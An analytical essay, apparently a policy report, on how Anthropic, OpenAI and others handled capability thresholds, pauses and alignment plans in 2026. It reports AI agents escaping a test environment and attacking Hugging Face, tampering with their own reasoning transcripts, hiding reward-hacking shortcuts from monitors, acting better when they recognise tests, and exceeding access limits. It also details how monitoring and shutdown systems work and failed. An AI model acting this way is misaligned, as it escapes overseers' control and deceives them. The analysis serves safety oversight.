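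The August report gave a similar result. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold for automated research.

The terms of these reviews limit what the public can learn from them. Anthropic could have vetoed the review of another part of the August report or cut any passage from it, though Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that it made no cuts. In another case, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers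 move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about the risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, publishes an AI Safety Index that compares companies. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight developers in six areas, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest overall grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind had a C. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which includes plans for controlling AI more capable than people. These grades are judgments about published plans, and the institute has strong views of its own. Still, Anthropic's promise to pause was in force when the panel graded the company, and it did not convince the experts that Anthropic had a credible plan for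 the worst cases.

The new policy had its first serious test in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated research, judging by what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Karnofsky's argument about incentives predicts this candor, since a company can declare a threshold more freely when crossing it no longer forces a pause. For the same reason, the declaration required less of Anthropic than the critics would have wanted. It triggered the plans in the bottom row of the table above, several of which Anthropic was already working on.

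### Whether "fantasy document" fits

Clarke calls a plan that reassures people but could not work a "fantasy document". The term does not fit ASL-3, because Anthropic has put those safeguards into operation. The later levels of the company's old policy come closer to fitting it. The policy reassured many people, but Anthropic had barely defined those levels and now thinks some might have been impossible to reach alone.

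But the oil companies at Valdez had claimed they could clean up a huge spill, while Anthropic said only that it would wait for the later safeguards. Waiting is technically easy, since any company can stop training a model. The doubt was whether Anthropic would be willing to wait, and Williams and Freund had already thought that unlikely.

The term fits Version 3.0 less well than its predecessor, because a company that openly declines to guarantee safety offers little reassurance. The length and detail of the Risk Reports could still give false comfort. Mowshowitz, in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, says he was wrong to expect little from them, since the August edition disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information. He is less convinced by Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would catch a badly misbehaving model. In one of the company's tests, models had unintended internet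 access and hacked real websites in three cases, and Anthropic noticed only when problems at OpenAI prompted a review of past tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale", which is more honest than leaving it out but does not prepare the company for such a jump.

Anthropic's actions at the end of November, nine months after it withdrew the promise, made it a little clearer whether it would ever hold back. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model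 As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

In the spring, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period and did itself significant harm by pausing. The six-week delay was fairly short, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose on the news. The delay shows that Anthropic can choose to slow down when investors approve, but it is weaker evidence of whether the company would pause for a year with a rival about to take the lead.

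## What happened when capabilities arrived early

Developers and their critics disagree about whether an if-then commitment still works when a dangerous ability arrives before the safeguards are ready. The events of 2026 are a fairly direct test. AI models got better at breaking into computer networks faster than evaluators had forecast, and OpenAI reached its own Critical threshold for cybersecurity while it was still building the safeguards.

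### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and measures how far AI models can get in attacking them unaided. One range, The Last Ones, is a small, weakly defended network that takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second.

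AISI then built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both of OpenAI's Astra models broke into it in every completed run.

| Model | Range | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
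| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

A later version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step hack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

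The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do with Astra, but a better one to the risk inside a company, where developers also lower a model's safeguards to test its capabilities.

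AISI also estimates how long a hacking task a leading model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten its projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Suppose a developer's threshold was three doublings away and its safeguards needed 18 months. The developer would have 24 months on the first estimate and about 14 on the second. Even if work on the safeguards stayed on schedule, they would go from being six months early to about four months late.

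In November, OpenAI published a broader measurement: the pre-training loss of 13 models on a sample of the company's own computer code. Pre-training loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

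### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model, and had deliberately lowered their safeguards. Thousands of AI agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped the test environment. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and shut it down.

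OpenAI had a monitoring system, but by its own account the system concentrated on models that its staff were using and on its largest reinforcement learning (RL) runs, because it considered those the riskiest. The system did not cover all the other training and testing in which models could use tools. In its first statement on the attack, quoted by Scientific American, OpenAI accepted that it needed better "cyber protections during evaluation time, and monitoring during internal testing".

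OpenAI's public products had stronger safeguards. The company later tested them and concluded that they would have prevented the attack if they had been switched on. It had designed them for customers who might misuse a model, but the danger came from a model in its own laboratory. This fits the Preparedness Framework, which applied most of its requirements for models rated High, as GPT-5.6 Sol was, at release.

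Safety experts had already claimed in February that OpenAI broke its own rules by leaving out safeguards against misaligned behavior that its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said this model had not shown. Fortune (2026) pointed out in July that the models in the Hugging Face attack had reportedly worked on their own for days, which seems to meet OpenAI's condition.

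Since the attack, OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which agents it was testing took unauthorized actions on the internet. In June, one agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website with health statistics. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the Australian authorities heard about it only in September, though OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached individual patients' records. An incident like that could have served as a signpost if somebody had noticed it and reported it before July.

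After the attack, OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each job before letting it resume. In late July it also paused RL training for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It did not announce this pause until 18 August.

### Astra reaches the threshold

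Astra was a different model, which OpenAI says was not involved in the July attack. After several days of tests, the company concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and announced this the next day.

The framework required safeguards during development at this level but had never specified them, so OpenAI had to settle the details as it went. It listed stricter controls it was introducing, including isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet the new standard and began monitoring the model for dangerous actions whenever it acted as an agent, including in training and tests. OpenAI also told the White House that it would delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes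 this as possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing down one of its models because of the model's cyber abilities.

In its 18 August announcement, OpenAI was more specific about what had changed. It disclosed the two-week halt and said that its largest planned RL run was still on hold while it did smaller runs to check how the models behaved. "A significant number" of Astra jobs also remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.

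The new monitoring system uses simple detectors to check the model's internal activity at every step. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which are slower and use more compute, to read the model's reasoning and look at what it did. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

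OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run them. That is a lot for a company short of computing, and it helps explain why nobody had extended the monitoring to every test before something went wrong.

On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run, 39 days after it discovered the attack on Hugging Face. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. In one of the tests behind this decision, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and combined them into a working attack. OpenAI also said that Astra's safeguards were now good enough for release.

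It then released the model as GPT-6 Astra, initially limiting the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. The public version had more training to refuse dangerous requests. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters were supposed to catch dangerous requests the model did not refuse.

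OpenAI also built a test based on the July attack. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking exercises and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. But in a different simulation, which AISI published on 28 September, Astra attacked software suppliers without authorization more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Both results can be true, because a model can learn to avoid one kind of misbehavior and still do another. OpenAI's test covers the kind that had already embarrassed the company, so I give AISI's result more weight as a guide to the next incident.

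### The second pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an agent being tested on a search task reached the internet without permission and sent questions to a public chatbot. It was the first such incident OpenAI had reported since it announced the new controls. The harm was slight, and OpenAI rated the incident as less serious than the earlier ones, but its response included the first reported use of the alert system in a real emergency.

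| | OpenAI's target | On 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Within 30 minutes | Within 15 minutes |
| Human response | Teams paged when the alert is raised | Acknowledged 3 minutes after the alert |
| Stop, unless it is a false alarm | Within 30 minutes of the alert | Automatic shutdown failed, and someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later |

On those targets, the run should have ended within about 45 minutes, but it lasted up to two hours and 48 minutes. The detectors did better than OpenAI had promised, and a person knew of the problem almost at once, so the delay came entirely from the last step. OpenAI had tested its detectors and barriers, but the automatic shutdown did not happen when it was needed.

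Five days later OpenAI announced a second pause, this one covering training, testing and any use of tools by its most capable models. The company said it would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and making further attempts to break its own defenses. It abandoned the training run of the model involved and planned a new one with better alignment training. OpenAI also said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

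### Anthropic's restricted release

Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April, when it offered Mythos Preview only to a restricted group. Axios reports that a safer version followed in June. The policy Anthropic had adopted in February did not require this restriction, because none of its four thresholds covered customers using a model for cyberattacks.

This is some evidence against the view that a developer will slow down only if it has bound itself in advance. The evidence is limited because a developer gives up less by restricting a release than by stopping work. Anthropic could still earn money from the approved customers and use the model for its own research.

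Restricting access keeps the model away from criminals but doesn't change how it behaves when the developer is testing it. Anthropic's models hacked real websites during tests too, although ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) notes that only OpenAI's had escaped from a closed test. In the other cases, the developers had given the models internet access, sometimes by accident.

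Anthropic had also begun preparing for this second danger. Fortune (2026) reported that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April, cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, and built a tool that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test. Moving the engineers was a hedging action that began months before the attack on Hugging Face. It did not prevent Anthropic's own incidents, but it shows that a developer looking at the same trend in the spring could see a reason to spend money on security.

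### What made OpenAI stop

On a favorable reading, OpenAI's threshold worked. The company tested Astra before releasing it, got a worrying result and acted within a day, without waiting to be certain. TEPCO, by contrast, responded to its 15.7-meter tsunami estimate by commissioning a study. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and argued that pacing means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay.

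The company also had reasons not to stop. Liu (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's revenue, which had grown by 18 percent in a quarter while its operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Liu also reported that online commenters suspected "paused for safety" could become a convenient explanation for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders cannot easily rule this out because they must take OpenAI's word for the new safeguards. But OpenAI later admitted that those safeguards had failed, which a company interested only in appearances would have preferred not to do.

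The dates are a bigger problem for the favorable reading. OpenAI began its two-week halt to training in late July but did not reach its conclusion about Astra until 6 August, so the threshold cannot have prompted the halt. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). In its own post of 1 September, however, it described the halt as coming after that incident and as a way to strengthen its training systems. The second pause also followed an incident rather than a test result.

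The threshold itself led OpenAI to monitor all of Astra's tool use, apply its strictest security to the model, and suspend any Astra work that did not meet these requirements. It probably also helped keep the largest run on hold, since OpenAI cited both the attack and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down. These are real achievements for a commitment that critics expected the company to ignore. But OpenAI would have had even less ready on 7 August if the July attack had not already forced it to start rebuilding its security.

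The less favorable reading is that the company began to prepare only after the event. OpenAI had treated a model as High for cybersecurity since February, so it had about six months' warning that Critical might be next. In April, AISI published evidence that another company's model could take over a small network. On the day of the announcement, Constantin (2026) asked in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* whether OpenAI had caught the problem in time, and noted that OpenAI's agents had escaped from tests at least three times in three weeks.

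OpenAI could have begun work in February on most of the safeguards it built in August. Isolating the computers that run untrusted code, blocking their internet access and monitoring every test with tools did not require knowing anything about Astra, and all of it would have been useful for GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers argue that they cannot design safeguards for a model nobody has seen, which is a good argument about alignment training but a weak one about these measures.

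OpenAI might reply that speed is the whole advantage of an if-then commitment. The company took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to safeguards it considered good enough for release. If safeguards take less than a month, a developer loses little by waiting until a test shows they are needed, and avoids paying for protection it might never use.

This reply has two problems. First, the approach needs a test result to arrive before the harm does. That happened with Astra, but in July the first clear warning was the attack itself, by models that OpenAI had not rated Critical. Second, safeguards built in a hurry may not work. The September incident exposed a gap in the network barriers as well as the failed shutdown.

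Hindsight makes all this look easier to foresee than it was. The head of Hugging Face called the attack "possibly the first of its kind", and before July it might have been reasonable to think such an attack unlikely. But the February complaint about missing safeguards had warned of this particular danger. The missing precautions would also have been a fairly small burden compared with the delays that followed. On balance, the framework only just coped with Astra, and it did not cope with the rise in ability that came before it.

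### Whether progress was still continuous

Some 2026 results look like a clear violation of approximate continuity, Google DeepMind's assumption that steady growth in inputs will not bring sudden jumps in capability. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, while its successor always did, and AISI has described the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as "jumps".

Part of this comes from how a cyber range is scored: an attack succeeds only if every step does. If an attack has 32 steps and a model gets only one try at each, for example, a modest improvement at each step can turn near-certain failure into likely success.

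| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

These figures are only an illustration, because real models can retry a failed step, but AISI's results follow the same pattern. On The Last Ones, the best earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 and finished three times. The average number of steps completed rose by just over a third, but counting only finished attacks would make the ability look entirely new.

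Tests with graded difficulty also show a large gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, but not a jump from no capability to full capability. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes measuring this gain on real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The bend in OpenAI's pre-training loss is harder to attribute to scoring, since loss has no pass mark. But a bend in the results violates approximate continuity only if the inputs did not also bend. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that they did. On this account, OpenAI had been failing to scale up its pre-training for two years. Around March 2026 it solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and trained several larger models in quick succession. The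 bend in METR's graph falls at about the same time. The writer does not claim to have proved this, but thinks anyone who prefers a more dramatic explanation should first show why this one fails.

Efficiency gains would have a similar effect. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a comment that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power better rather than having more of it. A count of chips alone would therefore make progress look more abrupt than it was.

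Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss describes the base model, before the developer applies RL. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, largely because of RL. Loss can also show a change that capability measures do not. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports a break in the trend for loss that did not appear in two broader indexes of capability. METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

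The evidence from 2026 does not refute approximate continuity, but it shows how little protection the assumption gives. OpenAI's plans had not allowed for gains this large, so it experienced a capability jump whether or not its models were improving smoothly. Its safety staff needed weeks to move jobs to secure computers and test the barriers, and smooth progress did not give them that time if it was several times faster than before.

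If gw is right about the cause, OpenAI also had a kind of warning that no outsider had, because its managers would have known months ahead that they were about to train much larger models with two years of improvements. They could not have known exactly which abilities would result, but they could have scheduled the new monitoring and isolated test environments for the same months as the training.

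## What developers would do if alignment research fell behind

OpenAI knew within days of testing Astra that the model might have crossed a capability threshold. No comparable test could have shown that the company's alignment research was late. Research is late when nobody has yet made a needed discovery, and this doesn't become apparent on any particular day. Developers have nevertheless written about this scenario since 2023, and some of them said what they would do.

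### Two plans from 2023

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published six months before the company's first scaling policy, starts by acknowledging that nobody knows how hard alignment will be. It describes three scenarios, the last with a milder variant, and gives a response to each.

| Scenario | What it means | Anthropic's planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are already largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses, and perhaps turn to problems such as shifts in international power |
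| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but enough research and engineering can prevent it | Identify the risks, and find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
| Near-pessimistic | Close to the scenario below | Perhaps put collective effort into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Gather evidence of this, and sound the alarm so that the world's institutions can prevent such systems |

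A serious lag in alignment research belongs in the third row, which Anthropic covered in one sentence. The company did at least name this possibility, but it did not say who could declare that the scenario had arrived, and it set aside no money for a halt. In the worst case, the decisive step was left to institutions that had made no commitments.

Anthropic also saw that it would be hard to tell which scenario it was in. It warned that the signs "may be sudden and hard to spot", and that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until somebody built very powerful AI. It therefore said it should always act as though it might be in one of the bad scenarios unless it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't. This rule is demanding, but Anthropic did not say which actions the rule would forbid.

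The company expected its research to matter most in the intermediate scenarios. That expectation is a sensible basis for dividing a research budget but a poor one for contingency planning, because an organization most needs a fallback when its main work fails.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The company gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (*Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI, 2023). It also promised the team a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a very large scale.

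The July 2027 deadline would have made a delay obvious, but OpenAI published almost nothing about what would happen if the research was late. It admitted that success was not guaranteed, and said in a footnote that it hoped the team's findings would at least help people plan if the team could not reach very high confidence. That left the fallback to be worked out later. In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI does promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. That would ease a race against a careful rival who was ahead, but it doesn't cover what to do if alignment research is late.

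OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team before its deadline. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the team's work to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had never given the team the fifth of the company's computing power it had been promised.

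Both companies then relied on their safety frameworks. Anthropic's promise to pause would have applied if alignment research fell behind, but the company dropped it in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would let less careful rivals set the pace. OpenAI's framework can still require a halt if safeguards are missing at the Critical threshold. In both frameworks, though, capability tests trigger the response, so a developer could fall a year behind on alignment without triggering one, as long as its models stayed below the next threshold.

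### Reading the signs

A developer that wanted a separate signpost for alignment might count how often its models misbehave, but an accident at Google shows how such a count can mislead.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run that included a penalty for taking shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, such as writing code that only passes the tests. The company accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of trouble. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

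Anyone who counted only the shortcuts the model discussed would have wrongly concluded that it had improved a lot. Google avoided this mistake by also measuring the shortcuts the model didn't mention, and it cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what models write in their reasoning. Written records can also be unreliable without such an accident. According to Sam Manning of GovAI, quoted in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to alter the transcripts of their own reasoning.

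Behavior in tests is also hard to interpret because models often recognize a test. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during an evaluation. AISI later reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that newer Claude models attacked less often in the same situation, but more often said that they were being tested. The newer models may be better aligned, or they may have behaved well because they thought they were being watched.

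A developer learns much less from a safety test if a dangerous model can recognize the test and behave well during it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its model has a dangerous hidden tendency. Its test catches 90 percent of models that have one and never flags a model that doesn't. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20 to about 2 percent. Now suppose a dangerous model recognizes the test four times out of five and behaves well when it does. The test then catches only 18 percent of dangerous models, and the chance that a model that passes is dangerous is still 17 percent, so the developer has learned almost nothing from the pass.

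When its biology tests gave ambiguous results, Anthropic could apply stricter safeguards because it had already built them. A developer that suspects its alignment methods don't work can't do the same if nobody has discovered a better method. It can restrict and monitor the model, but if it doubts that those measures are enough, the remaining precaution is to stop.

Stopping is very expensive, so executives will want strong evidence before they order it. An ambiguous result always allows a more comfortable interpretation, and executives can sincerely believe it. A manager who saw the 61 percent fall, for example, could conclude that training was going well.

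### Having AI do the research

Superalignment's central idea, using AI to help with alignment research, outlasted the team. Google DeepMind's list of assumptions shows that its researchers also expect to need AI for some of the safety research. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that alignment work makes models more honest and so better able to help with further alignment work. If AI greatly speeds up the rest of AI research, it is hard to see how safety researchers could keep pace without using it too.

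The plan depends on the assumption that AI will help alignment research enough, and early enough, to make up for how much it helps everything else. Take the developer that expects its models to reach a dangerous threshold in 24 months but needs 30 months to finish the safeguards. Suppose that after a year, with 12 months of capability work and 18 months of alignment work remaining, AI starts to speed up both.

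| Effect of AI from month 12 | Threshold reached | Safeguards ready | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| Both kinds of research go twice as fast | Month 18 | Month 21 | 3 months |
| Capability research goes three times as fast, alignment research 1.5 times | Month 16 | Month 24 | 8 months |

The second row is only partly good news. A developer that stops at the threshold would have a shorter wait for safeguards. One that carries on would make as much progress in those three months as it would have made in six at the old pace, so its model would be just as far past the threshold when the safeguards arrived. To close the gap, AI would have to speed up alignment research at least 1.5 times as much as capability research (18 ÷ 12).

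There is some reason to expect alignment research to fall behind capabilities research, because its results are harder to measure. Developers can quickly test whether a new training technique lowers a model's error. Success in alignment includes good behavior when nobody is checking, which is by definition hard to measure. Anthropic compares supervising a more capable system to a novice judging a chess grandmaster, whose bad moves only a strong player would notice. Supervisors might similarly struggle to tell an AI system's bad ideas for aligning its successor from its good ones.

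Early experience with AI reviewers is not encouraging. After the Hugging Face attack, investigators used AI tools to go through the agents' records. Alan Chan, who works with Manning at GovAI, told reporters that the tools were "super, super unreliable", Gioino reports. That is one remark about one investigation, and newer tools may be more reliable.

Defenders of the plan can point out that checking a result is often easier than finding it. If an AI system reports a hidden flaw in another model, it can supply an input that triggers the flaw, and people can test that input themselves. This makes AI systems most useful for finding flaws and less useful for showing that no serious ones remain, which a developer needs to know before it continues.

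The plan also has no fallback. If models turn out to be untrustworthy, alignment research will be behind and developers won't be able to use the models to catch up. TEPCO's plan to borrow electricity from the reactor next door had the same weakness.

### Safety goals and safety cases

Anthropic and OpenAI have each added something more concrete in 2026. By 2 April, Anthropic had met two of the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap by launching "moonshot" research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects. The goal of matching outside bounty hunters followed in October.

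This is a better record than many voluntary plans achieve. But the company could launch a project and finish a report on time while alignment research fell further behind. The bounty goal is more informative because Anthropic's own testers had to match an outside group, although it measures protection against misuse, not whether the model is aligned. A roadmap can work as a signpost for late research only if some of its goals are results the research might fail to produce.

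OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September set out what a safety case for a training run should contain. A safety case is usually an argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains. Arguing that a training run is safe is harder because the system changes during the run. OpenAI calls such safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of ability brings its own complexity.

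Bu (2026), writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure in detail. The team that wants to train the model must explain how it will align, contain and monitor it. The team must also look for flawed training tasks that would reward cheating, check for signs that the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, and keep tamper-proof records of what its agents do.

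Another employee then looks for holes in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and writes up both in a dissent report. The team has to answer the report. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If a later discovery, such as a new software flaw, might invalidate the argument, a plan for pausing every affected run takes effect immediately. Runs also pause automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.

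Several of these rules address reasons organizations leave bad cases out of their plans. An employee who raises doubts about a launch may suffer for it, but the author of a dissent report has been assigned to raise them. OpenAI also includes safety in the performance reviews of the leaders in charge of a run.

The individual vetoes make it more likely that leaders will stop a flawed run. Suppose three leaders each independently have an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw. If stopping a run takes a majority, they will stop it half the time. If one veto is enough, they will stop it seven times out of eight. The real improvement is smaller, because the three read the same documents and work for the same company, whose revenue depends on the next model.

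Together, the rules come close to a contingency plan for a single run, with a condition, a response and people authorized to carry it out. They do not specify how strong the evidence for alignment must be. If current alignment methods were not good enough, a conscientious leader would have to veto one run after another, perhaps for a year, with no agreed way to fund the delay. OpenAI was still introducing the guidelines when it published them and expected to revise them within weeks.

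### Buying time

If alignment research can't be hurried, developers can instead slow the rest of AI development, and they now say openly that they may need to. OpenAI said it paused in August partly because its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the risks. Pacing development in this way is the contingency plan for late alignment research, and most of the work on it in 2026 has gone into making it possible for companies to slow down together.

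Employees acted first, in July 2026, when staff at several leading companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts 1,134 signatories, and IFP, an American think tank, gives a later figure of more than 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Their request is a hedge because it would give the government tools to slow AI development in an emergency without committing it to use them.

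Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second is the Hugging Face attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

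Opponents of a slowdown often ask what anyone would do with the extra time. Amodei thinks there was no good answer in 2023, when using the available models to study the alignment of powerful AI was like using bacteria to study human psychology. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can now study these behaviors. On this view, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

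The September plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Then companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies seek agreements with authoritarian states, as far as they can verify them. The evaluators come first because a company is unlikely to slow down on a rival's word alone.

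In November, Amodei outlined a law that would make this mandatory. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The wait would matter more as AI research got faster. If a developer needs six months to build each much stronger model, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by about half. If automated research cuts the building time to two months, the same wait more than doubles the cycle, to about five months. However fast research became, the wait would limit a developer to about four such models a year.

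But the wait is short compared with the time Amodei wants to gain. It would take four to six such waits to gain one extra year, and the developer in the earlier example, whose safeguards are six months late, would still be at least three months short after one. A wait also ends on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has learned anything. A block on training could last as long as the research took, so the power to impose one is closer to a contingency plan for this scenario.

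OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Constantin, the limits would loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control.

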